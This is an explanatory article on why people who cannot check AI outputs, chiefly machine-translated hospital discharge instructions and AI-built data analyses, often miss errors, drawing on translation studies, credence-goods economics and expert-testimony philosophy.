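# Reliability of AI outputs when the user cannot judge whether they are correct

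## What it means to be unable to check an answer

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how consistently it gives correct output across the cases people use it for, including the rare and severe ones. Users often cannot judge this themselves. They ask AI systems to translate medical instructions, suggest diagnoses, draft legal filings or build spreadsheets because they lack the knowledge to do the work, so they also cannot tell whether the result is right. Economists and philosophers studied the same problem among people who relied on doctors, mechanics and expert witnesses, well before such software was common. Machine translation, whether by a dedicated translation model or a general language model, is the clearest example because users cannot judge a text in a language they do not read.

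Researchers at Seattle Children's Hospital compared software with professional translators on discharge instructions, the written directions that families take home. One English instruction was to check, before each feeding, that the nasogastric tube was in the right place. This tube carries liquid food through the nose to the stomach, and if its end lies in the airway, the food can reach the lungs. In the translation, "nasogastric tube" became "test tube". Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, list this as an example of the worst grade of error, for mistakes that harm the patient. They do not say which language it occurred in, or whether the software or a human translator made it. No family received the translation, because the researchers produced it for scoring. The hospital's plan for a later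 pilot with real patients still had human translators double-checking the software (Healthcare Brew, 2024).

The doctor or nurse who wrote the English sentence would have known at once that no test tube belonged in it, but only if they could read the translation. A parent could read the translation but had nothing to compare it with. A parent who had practised with the tube on the ward might have guessed what the sentence should say, while another might have skipped the step. The scorers were professional translators who saw both texts side by side, so they could see the mismatch. They could not always tell how much an error mattered, and two pediatricians rescored the errors whose clinical effect the translators had marked as uncertain.

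A non-expert here is someone who lacks the knowledge to judge a particular output, whatever their general education. A physician who reads no Chinese is a non-expert on a Chinese leaflet, even if it describes a treatment they know well. One respondent in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) trusted an app that recommends restaurants more than one that recommends investments because he knew little about finance. Beginners with spreadsheets also lack the knowledge to judge the output, according to *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026), and may have to take an AI-built model on trust.

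Being unable to check an answer is close to normal for users of machine translation. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not professional translators. That figure overstates the number of non-experts as defined here, since a bilingual nurse with no training in translation may well catch a translation error. But many people use the software because they do not know one of the two languages. *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi, 2022) points out that designers of AI safeguards tend to assume users know enough to assess an output and find an alternative when it is bad. A doctor using translation software often lacks this knowledge.

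### Accuracy, reliability, trust and reliance

Suppose a clinic runs 100 leaflets through translation software, and 90 come out correct and 10 wrong. For each one, a nurse who cannot read the language decides whether to hand it over or call a translator.

| | Nurse hands it over | Nurse calls a translator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Wrong translation | 8 | 2 | 10 |

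The software's average accuracy is 90%. Over-reliance means acting on a wrong output, which the nurse does with eight of the ten wrong leaflets. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output, which she does with five of the 90 correct ones. Her decisions match the quality of the leaflet 87 times out of 100. If she had handed over every leaflet, they would have matched 90 times. Whether her caution was worthwhile depends on what the two wrong leaflets she stopped would have told the families. If one of them was about a feeding tube, stopping it justified five unnecessary calls to a translator. She cannot make this calculation herself, because she knows only that she handed over 93 leaflets and held back seven, not which ones were correct.

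Average accuracy doesn't measure how serious the errors are. A rival program with 95 correct leaflets would score higher, but would be the worse choice if its five errors changed doses while the first program's ten only garbled the name of a department. The average also depends on the test material. Mehandru and colleagues warn that a test set unlike the population a system will serve can inflate its score, and that even very good systems occasionally fail. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt add in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) that a source can be reliable on average without indicating the limits of its reliability in a particular case.

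Some software displays a confidence figure with each answer, and the figure's usefulness depends on both its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. If the clinic's program showed 90% beside every leaflet, its calibration over the 100 leaflets would be perfect, but the nurse still couldn't tell which ten to hold back. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A program that showed 70% beside each correct leaflet and 60% beside each wrong one would be badly calibrated, since all of its 70% answers would be right and all of its 60% answers wrong. But it would be far more useful to the nurse, provided someone had discovered that pattern.

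Trust is an attitude that often accompanies the act of relying on something, but a person may rely on a translation while trusting it very little. Mehandru and colleagues describe health workers who turn to free online translation when no other language service is available. One of the 20 clinicians they interviewed, a nephrologist, explained that one or two short questions did not justify the time it takes to call an interpreter.

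Researchers commonly measure appropriate reliance by whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, as in the table. Karnatak and colleagues object that this measure leaves out the user's reasons. Someone may accept a correct answer after looking at the evidence, or because the interface encouraged them to accept it. All 85 of the nurse's correct acceptances could be of the second kind, in which case they would give no assurance about the next hundred leaflets.

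### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists call a purchase of this kind a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, extending an earlier classification by Phillip Nelson. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate the older categories with everyday purchases. Petrol is an ordinary good with well-known characteristics, clothes are search goods, which people inspect before buying, and wine is an experience good, whose quality they learn by drinking it. A car repair is a credence good because a good result does not show that the work was needed. New brake shoes work whether or not the old ones were faulty, as Emons notes in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997), and a patient who has lost a healthy appendix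 still recovers. Good work can also look bad, since a tooth may start to hurt soon after a competent check-up.

The same is true of translated discharge leaflets. If the child does well, the family learns nothing about the translation, because most children might have done well regardless. If the child does badly, the cause might be the illness, the handling of the tube or the leaflet. Clinicians interviewed by Mehandru and colleagues also had this problem. When a patient with little English misunderstood them, they could not easily tell whether the cause was a mistranslation or the patient's unfamiliarity with medical terms in their own language. Some patients also said "yes" whenever they were asked if they had understood.

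Market feedback depends on customers noticing a bad deal, as when someone disappointed by a wine buys a different one next time and warns friends. A family that doesn't know its translated leaflet is wrong has no reason to complain, so a vendor gains little from making fewer dangerous errors when buyers cannot see the difference. Ratings can sometimes help, however. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved outcomes in a credence goods market, while giving consumers the means to diagnose their own problem did not. But people who cannot read a translation can rate little beyond its speed and the app's ease of use.

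The harm from being unable to judge expert advice can show up in aggregate figures. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This gap is what one would expect if patients who can judge the advice receive different advice, but it does not prove that surgeons operated needlessly, because doctors' families may be healthier for other reasons.

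Dulleck and Kerschbamer also work out when a market can keep experts honest on its own. Customers must be alike, and it must be efficient for the same expert to diagnose and repair. In addition, either the customer must be able to verify what the expert did, as when a mechanic puts the old part in the trunk of the car, or the expert must be liable if the problem persists. Translation fits neither alternative well. The user has the whole translation and still cannot verify it. Liability would require someone to show that the translation was wrong and caused the harm, which takes the expertise the user lacked.

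Erlei tested both remedies in experimental markets. Consumers had either a big or a small problem, and experts, who knew which it was, chose the treatment and the price. Among human players, liability made the market more efficient, but verifiability did not. When language models acted as the experts and no liability applied, human consumers were less willing to approach them.

The economics carries over only partly. In both the model and the experiments, the expert gets a free and accurate diagnosis, and the danger is that he exploits it. A translation vendor may be honest and still not know which of its leaflets contains the test tube. The economists' remedies change the seller's incentives, but here the seller may lack the same information that the buyer lacks.

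### Judging the source instead of the answer

A person who cannot judge a claim may still have grounds for judging whoever makes it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered a layperson who hears two putative experts contradict each other and has no opinion in the field that he is confident enough to use. John Hardwig had earlier held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman answered that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. The alternative is to try to settle the disputed question oneself, which even a later critical reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, calls extremely unpromising.

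Goldman considers five sources of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: how the experts perform in argument, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. An AI user often starts from a weaker position than this novice because they have only one output and no rival to compare it with.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, because much of what experts say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot judge whether it is true. The novice can notice that one side keeps answering objections and the other never does, and may take this as a sign that the first side knows more. Goldman is wary of quick, smooth delivery, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. A chatbot can produce smooth arguments on request and in any quantity. Karnatak and colleagues cite research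 in which users treated fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even where it did not reflect accuracy. Some outputs, such as a translated leaflet, usually come with no argument to assess.

Agreement is something an AI user can get cheaply, and Carpuat and colleagues report that some people do compare the output of several translation tools. Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory when this is worth anything. Let H be the claim that a translation is correct, x the event that one source endorses it and y the event that another does. The weight of the joint endorsement is

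P(x and y | H) / P(x and y | not H) = (P(x | H) / P(x | not H)) × (P(y | x and H) / P(y | x and not H)).

If the first source endorses 80% of correct translations and 20% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds of correctness by four, which raises even odds to a probability of 80%. If the second source then agrees with the first nine times in ten, whether or not the translation is correct, its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or one, and the probability stays at 80%. A second source that judged independently with the same accuracy would multiply the odds by four again and raise the probability to about 94%. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that the principle behind this does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The practical worry remains for AI systems, because two programs that learned from much the same texts may well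 make the same mistakes, and a user seldom knows how much they have in common.

In Goldman's account, credentials summarize the judgment of other experts. A human translator can show a professional certificate. For AI systems, the nearest equivalents are benchmark scores and regulatory approval. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) finds both inadequate for high-stakes questions of judgment, because benchmarks tend to be narrow and regulators rarely have the specialist knowledge to design the tests. The paper also proposes its own system to fill that gap, which creates some incentive to describe the gap as wide. Mehandru and colleagues had already called for randomized trials and endorsement by a relevant governing body before hospitals deploy translation tools.

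Evidence that a source has a stake in the answer is often easier for a novice to obtain. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those that drug companies paid for. An AI user can likewise ask who built a system and what they sell. In Erlei's experiments, human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. The market became much more efficient when consumers could see that objective. But this is evidence about motive, and nobody stood to gain in the test tube example.

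Goldman thinks a track record may be the best source of evidence of all, but a novice needs some way to judge it. He answers that a claim can be impossible for a novice to check at one time and easy at another. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will know. Someone who keeps getting such things right must have knowledge that others lack, particularly where a lucky guess is improbable. Ordinary use tests some AI outputs in this way, as when a user tries a suggested repair and sees whether it fixes the boiler. But someone reading a translation may never find out whether it was right, so even years of daily use may not give them a track record they can judge. The evidence they do have is second-hand, from studies in which qualified people scored a sample. Martos and colleagues caution that their results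 hold for the specific model they tested, and that models are changing rapidly.

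## Why a non-expert sees some errors and misses others

A user can catch an error in an AI system's output only if four conditions are met. The error has to leave a cue, meaning a feature of the output, or of what happens when someone uses it, that a correct output would not have. The user has to know enough to recognize that cue as a sign of a mistake. They have to look at the right part of the output with some attention. And they need something to compare it with, such as the original text, the raw data or a clear memory of what a nurse said.

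The chance of detection is therefore a product, in which each factor applies only to the errors that have passed the earlier steps:

P(detection) = P(cue) × P(knowledge | cue) × P(looking | cue, knowledge) × P(comparison | cue, knowledge, looking)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic gives families translated leaflets containing 100 errors, and that 60 of these errors leave a cue in the translation. The families know enough to recognize the cue in half of those cases, which leaves 30. They read attentively enough in 80% of the 30, which leaves 24, and they have something to compare the text with in half of the 24. They therefore catch 12 errors (100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5) and miss 88.

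A notice urging families to read carefully could raise the third factor to one at best, and the total to 15. Printing the English beside the translation would not help a family that knows no English. A bilingual relative in every family would supply the comparison in every case, which alone would double the total to 24. Comparing the texts would also create a cue for some of the other 40 errors, because a missing sentence is visible when the two are side by side.

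The factors are conditional because people tend to look harder at something that already seems odd, so a strong cue also raises the chance of looking. Multiplying separate averages for each step would hide this and make obscure errors seem easier to catch than they are.

### Three errors from the Seattle leaflets

Scorers for Martos and colleagues graded each error's severity from 1 (harm to the patient) to 5 (no effect on care). Three of the published examples differ greatly at each step. The paper gives them in English, but a family would have received them in another language.

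| Error | Patient who reads only the translation | Clinician who reads only English | Bilingual reader with both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Limping" became an unintelligible word (score 3, delays care) | A meaningless word in a list of reasons to call the cardiologist | A correct English list | The meaningless word next to "limping" |
| "Changes in sensation" became "changes in poetry" (score 2, impairs care) | A real word that makes no sense after surgery | A correct English sentence | "Poetry" next to "sensation" |
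| A line about taking rescue medication disappeared (score 1, harms patient) | A statement about not feeling good, with no advice on what to do | A correct English plan | The missing line, if they compare the texts line by line |

The unintelligible word is the easiest error for the patient to notice, because anyone who reads the language can tell that they don't know the word without checking it against anything else. But they still don't know that limping is a reason to call, and they may assume the word is a medical term and read on.

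The error in "changes in poetry" is slightly harder to spot because each word is fine on its own. The reader has to notice that poetry doesn't belong in a list of what to expect after an operation, which most adults would. Working out that the word should have been "sensation" is much harder, and a patient who later feels numb around the wound may not connect the numbness with that line.

Almost nothing in the translation reveals the third error. The English instructions were for the child to take rescue medications and the controller medicines listed below on "yellow zone" days, when the child does not feel good, to keep from getting worse. The translation stopped after "I do not feel good," leaving a correct and natural sentence. A parent who expected an instruction there might notice it was missing, especially if a nurse had gone through the plan with them, but a parent seeing such a plan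 for the first time has little reason to suspect an omission.

As with the feeding tube, the clinician's medical knowledge doesn't help if they don't know the language. Their only possible cue is that a translation missing a sentence may look short on the page, which is weak evidence because the same text varies in length between languages. The bilingual reader can catch all three errors if they have both texts. With only the translation, they are in much the same position as the patient and would probably miss the omission too.

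The errors in these examples range from the most visible and least severe to the least visible and most severe. This is not a general rule, because the researchers chose the examples to illustrate a scale, and the "test tube" error leaves a cue even though it is also in the worst grade. But a similar pattern can arise when a proofreader checks a translation without looking at the source. The proofreader will remove nonsense words and stray poetry but miss the omissions. The resulting leaflets contain fewer errors and read better, but a patient is less likely to catch any error that remains.

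### Pictures, programs, sums and the direction of translation

Whether a non-expert notices a visible error depends on what they already know. If an image generator draws a hand with six fingers, viewers can spot the error because everyone knows how many fingers a hand has, and they can compare the picture with their own hand. If it draws an edible mushroom with the gills of a poisonous one, the error is just as visible, but only someone who knows mushrooms will recognize it.

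When code crashes, the program stops and displays an error message, so even a user who can't program and isn't looking for mistakes learns that something has failed. But insecure code can pass every test a non-programmer would think of. Suppose a login page pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database command. Customers who type their names get in as they should. The flaw has a visible effect only when an attacker types a database command instead of a name. Testing the page a hundred times with ordinary names would make its owner more confident without revealing the flaw.

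Many coding tools run a program, read any error message and revise the code until the program runs without crashing. This helps, but it changes which errors are left. If a program starts with ten errors, six of which make it crash, the tool may remove those six and leave the other four. A user who checks only whether the program runs could have noticed the six at the start, but would see no sign of the four that remain.

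Anyone with a calculator can check the total of a column of figures, but a non-expert may miss a wrong choice of statistical test because the arithmetic may all be correct. Suppose a clinic measures the blood pressure of 20 patients before and after a treatment, and an AI system analyses the results as if they came from 40 different people. This ignores the fact that each patient serves as their own comparison, and may therefore miss a real effect. Someone who repeats the calculation will get the same number and feel reassured, even though they have repeated the same mistake.

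The test materials in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) include ten statements that an AI system might make about a dataset, four of which contain deliberate mistakes modelled on common failures. In one type of mistake, the code computes the right value but the statement misinterprets it, so a reader can find the mistake by comparing the statement with the result. In the other type, the code omits a filter that should have removed some of the records, so the statement agrees with the result but both are wrong. To catch this, the reader has to know that the filter was needed.

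Which translation errors a user can see depends on the direction of translation. Someone translating a foreign text into their own language can spot awkward or impossible wording, but not whether a smooth sentence matches the original. Someone translating out of their own language knows exactly what the text should say but has no cue to whether the translation says it. Carpuat and colleagues distinguish assimilation, using translation software to get the gist of a foreign text, from dissemination, sharing the translated text with others. Dissemination demands higher quality, but the sender often cannot judge the quality at all.

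Carpuat and colleagues report evidence that people who know only one of the two languages can interpret and even revise machine translations if they have background knowledge or a choice of alternative translations. But general language models can make users less likely to check a translation at all, because the models may translate something as part of a larger task, such as summarizing a set of documents, without the user realizing it.

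### Business staff and AI data analyses

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested how well people in marketing, sales and business development could find the flaws in an AI system's data analyses. The participants had degrees and used marketing data at work at least once a month, but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Ten of them judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical TV company. The analyses answered questions a manager might ask, such as why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates.

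A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote code for each task and revised it until it ran without crashing. It then described its methods and results in ordinary language. Virk and Liu corrected these descriptions where they did not match the code. Participants saw only the descriptions and had to list any errors or missing steps. Because the code already ran without crashing, the remaining flaws were in the approach.

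The researchers also took several steps to get participants to examine the AI's work closely. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before criticizing them. They earned $8, and the best three received another $6.

Even so, participants did not catch any flaw consistently. For many flaws, only one of the ten noticed, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. In one task, the model searched for the combination of prices, advertising and other factors that would produce the most sales, but it considered only levels the company had already tried. All ten participants missed this, though it takes no statistics to see that a company can spend more on advertising than it ever has.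 Most also missed that the analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, though accounting for them is basic marketing knowledge.

Participants found omissions especially hard to notice. They flagged faulty logic more often than missing elements, and when the model added new variables to help predict sales, nobody named another variable it should have added. A description of what the AI did contains no cue for what it failed to do. Like the parent with the shortened yellow-zone instruction, the reader would have needed some idea beforehand of what should be there.

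The participants still identified 79 flaws between them, 72% of which involved technical content. A chief marketing officer complained that one analysis offered no data or illustration to support its results. This was a fair point, because the AI had reported the model's accuracy only as a "mean squared error" of about 134 million. Other criticisms were mistaken, which shows that non-experts can also see signs of error where there are none. A real estate manager, for example, wanted more data for testing the model than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

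In a second survey, Virk and Liu tried to make the AI's decisions easier to notice. Eighteen new participants saw the descriptions broken into separate steps, and for half the tasks each step also came with two alternatives to what the AI had done. The clearest improvement was in a task that asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, where the AI had tested only $1,000. With separate steps alone, eight of nine people noticed this, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the steps came with alternatives, only four of nine did. The alternatives were often technical and may have drawn attention away from a simple mistake. On four of the eight tasks, though, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws.

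These groups are too small to show which format is better, and the second survey used newly generated analyses, so its results are not strictly comparable with those of the first. People may also catch more errors in data from their own company, where they know what last December looked like. A stronger model would make fewer of these mistakes. But with the warnings and bonuses, participants were presumably nearly as likely to look for errors as an employer could hope, and they still missed a lot.

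### Checking a claim against its evidence

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) shows the need for a comparison most clearly. In the study, 20 professionals at a large technology company, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, reviewed a plan and a finished data analysis without using AI. The researchers had planted eight defects, five of them in the text itself. For example, the analysis was about who had adopted a piece of software, but it included a statement that everyone who didn't use the software had been removed. Fourteen of the 20 professionals objected to that, and at least five caught each of the other four defects in the text.

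Readers could find the remaining three defects only by checking a claim against the code or the results. Three people caught one of them, a chart whose scale made tiny differences look dramatic, and nobody caught the other two. In one of the missed defects, everyone could read both the results and the discussion. The correlations were about −0.005, which means practically no relationship. The discussion explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean but left out that the analysis had found neither.

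Part of the gap comes from the study's design. The five defects in the text appeared in both the plan and the analysis, so people had two chances to catch them, while the other three appeared only in the analysis. In the analysis alone, between two and nine people caught each of the five. This narrows the gap, but nobody caught two of the other three. Participants also had only 30 minutes for the plan and the analysis together, and checking claims against evidence takes longer than reading.

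The same people had earlier used an AI coding agent to build a model that would predict which employees were likely to leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left. Without other direction, the agent tended to invent this information using a formula based on columns such as working patterns, then train a model to predict the result from the same columns. Such a circular model can reach an accuracy of 90% or more by recovering the formula, without learning anything about real departures. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 handed in a circular one, and none of those 11 noticed the problem.

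The warning sign in this case looked like good news. A data scientist may become suspicious when a first attempt at a hard prediction problem is nearly perfect, while someone else is pleased by the high score. Reading diligently doesn't help much without the data scientist's knowledge. One designer said she could not "really pick out issues" but would keep reading, and her finished work scored only 38% for validity.

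### Whether people look at all

Outside experiments, users get no bonus for finding mistakes, but many say they check for them anyway. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, matched to the population on characteristics such as age, region and income. They asked an open question about whether people checked results from generative AI, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. A quarter described comparing the answer with other sources.

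These are self-reports, and most people know they are expected to say they check. The sample also provides little information about people who skipped the question. Some respondents who did not check said they used AI only for unimportant things. Others said checking would defeat the purpose, including one who explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

What prompts people to check matters more for detection. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. This is a sensible way to save time if mistakes usually look suspicious, but Kelley and colleagues warn that people may skip verification when an output contains only errors that are hard to detect. Someone with this habit would probably look up "changes in poetry" but hand over the leaflet with the missing medication line without checking it.

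So the chance that a reader looks depends on the cue, which the product allows for because it uses conditional probabilities. Suppose there are two groups of 100 errors, and readers always have the knowledge and a comparison available. If 90 errors in the first group leave a cue and readers examine 90% of those, they catch 81. If only 20 errors in the second group leave a cue, and the cues are so faint that readers examine half of those errors, they catch ten. Readers catch about eight times as many errors in the first group, although it has only four and a half times as many cues.

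### Why fluency stands in for adequacy

A reader of a translation into their own language usually lacks the knowledge to judge its adequacy, which is how fully and correctly it conveys the meaning of the source. But they are very good at judging its fluency, which is how natural and well formed the text is, because a native speaker notices a garbled sentence without trying and without seeing the source. The reader wants to know whether the translation is right, but the question they can answer immediately is whether it reads well.

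Martindale and Carpuat (2018) named this problem in machine translation research in *Fluency Over Adequacy*. They ran a pilot survey on how people's trust in a translation system changed when they saw a bad translation among good ones. People reacted strongly to disfluent translations and much less to inadequate ones. Carpuat and colleagues, reviewing later work as well, also conclude that fluency errors tend to lower trust more, even though adequacy errors can be more misleading to someone who acts on the text.

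Fluency can be a reasonable guide to accuracy. Clumsy language in a human translation often means that the translator doesn't know the languages well and is therefore more likely to get the meaning wrong. Clumsy language can be a warning sign in machine translation too. In the Seattle study, the program's Somali translations scored low on average for both fluency and adequacy, while its Spanish translations scored much higher on both. A reader who distrusted the Somali translations because they were clumsy would have been right.

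Fluency can help a reader judge which system to distrust, but in a mostly fluent text it is almost no help in judging which sentence to distrust, and the sentence is what the reader acts on. "Take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" read equally well, and a plan with a line missing reads as well as a complete one. As software becomes more fluent, it will also produce fewer of the garbled sentences that used to put readers on their guard. This does no harm if the software's adequacy improves at the same pace, but if fluency improves faster, each remaining error becomes harder to notice.

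### The museum experiment

The 2018 pilot measured trust without controlling for whether an error affected a decision. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added that control in an experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The team, which included both researchers from the pilot, kept the 452 of 517 participating visitors who finished the task on their own. Of these, 63 reported knowing no Spanish, 353 reported knowing some and 36 reported a high level.

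Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a short message in Spanish about a place she had been, with an English translation. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and said how confident they were. They then learned whether they had chosen the right picture. The translations were correct in the first and last rounds and wrong in the middle two.

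Each visitor saw only one of three types of error, assigned at random:

- A fluency error without impact made the English odd but left enough information to choose the right picture. In one example, white speakers were hanging "from the aol" when they should have been hanging from a tree.
- An adequacy error without impact changed the meaning, but neither picture made the change matter.
- An adequacy error with impact changed the meaning in a way that pointed to the wrong picture.

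The researchers sometimes used the same mistranslation for both kinds of adequacy error. In one message, the woman said in Spanish that she had stepped on letters and signs of many languages, but the English translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages." The right picture showed a floor covered in characters. The mistake did little harm when the other picture showed a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen, but it suggested the wrong answer when the other picture showed a wall of sticky notes written by visitors. Whether an error matters therefore depends on the choice the reader faces as well as on the text.

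People with a high level of Spanish noticed all three types of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the fluency errors but missed both kinds of adequacy error. This fits the 2018 result and suggests that a little knowledge of the source language helps less than one might hope. Visitors with some Spanish could have compared the two texts, and the Spanish messages were only a sentence long.

Surprisingly, the group who knew no Spanish did not reliably notice any of the errors, including the fluency errors. They could read English, and native English speakers had been able to detect the fluency errors from the English alone when the researchers tested their materials.

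Xiao and colleagues think that people without Spanish relied on the translations because they had no strategy for assessing them and did not know what else to do. These people did not seem especially confident, since confidence rose with proficiency in Spanish. Another possible explanation is the question they had to answer. The English speakers who tested the materials judged whether the English was fluent, while the visitors judged whether it was a good translation of a Spanish sentence in front of them. Someone with no Spanish may well notice that "aol" is strange but be unable to tell whether the software made a mistake or the original contained an odd name, because they cannot usefully compare the translation with the Spanish.

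Misleading adequacy errors also made people with no Spanish or some Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, while those with a high level of Spanish did about equally well whatever the error. The main estimate in the researchers' statistical model is that a misleading error cuts the odds of choosing correctly to about a ninth of the odds with a correct translation. The type of error had no significant effect on confidence, so visitors could not rely on their own doubts to tell when they were being misled.

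Experiencing the consequences did make some difference. At the end, visitors rated on a five-point scale how willing they were to use the translator again. The average was 3.00 after adequacy errors without impact, 2.90 after those with impact and 2.81 after fluency errors. Both lower averages differed significantly from the first, though by no more than a fifth of a point. Visitors who had lost points to misleading errors were also more likely to say that they had compared the Spanish with the English, but this helped only those who knew Spanish well, and most did not.

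The finding about people with no Spanish rests on only 63 people, or about 21 per error type if spread evenly, and each person saw only two wrong translations. With so little data, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that they noticed nothing. The estimates for the 36 people with a high level of Spanish, about 12 per error type, are also rough, even though their ability to notice errors was large enough to detect. The middle group is large but loosely defined, since "some" Spanish could mean a few words from a holiday or several years of classes.

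The error types were not fully distinct. Xiao and colleagues had to construct short examples that suited the museum, and one of their fluency errors turned a stringed instrument into a "bristle instrument", which changes the meaning as well as the style. There were only four wrong translations of each type, so one odd sentence could have noticeably affected the results. Visitors also had to choose a picture every time, so the experiment does not show how often they would have declined to answer, or asked the Spanish speaker what she meant, if allowed.

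Museum visitors who volunteer for a language study probably pay more attention to translations than most people, so ordinary users would probably do worse than the results suggest. On the other hand, people might read a medical leaflet more carefully, since more is at stake than in finding a fictional lost item. After every round, the visitors also learned whether they had understood the message correctly, an advantage that the families in a hospital lack.

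## How often machine translation fails in hospitals, courts and asylum cases

Half of the translations in the museum experiment were deliberately wrong. In ordinary use, the share of wrong translations depends on the software, the language and the text. That share largely determines how much it matters that readers miss errors. A family that misses nine errors in ten is in little danger if one leaflet in 10,000 contains an error, but in a lot of danger if every leaflet does. Researchers have measured the share for hospital discharge instructions in more than a dozen languages, and it ranged from 0% to 97%. The evidence for policing, courts and asylum claims is mostly a handful of individual cases.

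### The Seattle discharge instructions

The test tube and the missing medication line come from a study of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024. Martos and colleagues chose them from various specialties and kept only the narrative text, without prefilled details such as the hospital's contact information. The texts ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243. A vendor's professional translators and a computer program each translated all 34 into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The researchers divided the texts into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words for scoring.

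Two professional translators per language, neither of whom had worked on the translations, scored them. Both graded the same six sets and compared their results, then split the rest. They were not told which versions came from the program, though clumsy wording may sometimes have revealed it. The same person scored the program's version and the human version of each instruction, so a scorer's strictness applied to both. An error counted as clinically impactful if it scored 1, 2 or 3 for severity, meaning it would at least delay care.

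| Language | Sections with an impactful error, program | Sections, professionals | Whole instructions with an impactful error, program | Whole instructions, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the program and the professionals each failed on ten of the 148 sections, and the difference in whole instructions (eight against four) could easily be due to chance. The program was clearly worse in the other three languages, with an impactful error in almost every Somali section.

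The program was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation model. The hospital had also tried a general language model from Microsoft, but its language staff preferred the dedicated one after a trial of two instructions per language. Its informatics leaders also worried that a language model would make things up. The 92% for Somali is therefore the error rate of one translation product, not of ChatGPT or its successors.

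Human translators also made errors. In Chinese, 59% of the instructions from the professional vendor contained at least one error that another professional expected to delay care or cause greater harm. Strict grading may explain some of this, since people assigned to grade errors probably find more of them than a parent would. Even so, a hospital that accepted only error-free translations would have to reject its human translators as well as the software.

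Without machine translation, families often would not get a professional translation either. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. For the rest, the realistic alternative to a flawed translation may be a leaflet they can't read. It isn't obvious which is safer, because a parent who can't read the leaflet may phone for help, while one who reads a wrong translation may not realize they need to.

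Comparisons between the four languages are less reliable than comparisons within them, because different people scored each language. Strict Chinese scorers, for example, would have raised the error rates for both human and machine translation. But strictness cannot explain the gap in Somali, because the same scorers found impactful errors in 13% of the human-translated sections and 92% of the machine-translated ones.

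### General language models on discharge instructions

The best result for a language model comes from an emergency department in Boston. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate 100 randomly chosen free-text instructions into Spanish, after refining their prompt on smaller batches. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters graded the translations on five scales, and any score of 3 or lower led to a review. The only review came after a grader objected to *conmoción cerebral* as a translation of "concussion". The term was accepted as one of several in normal use, which reduced the failure rate from 1% to zero.

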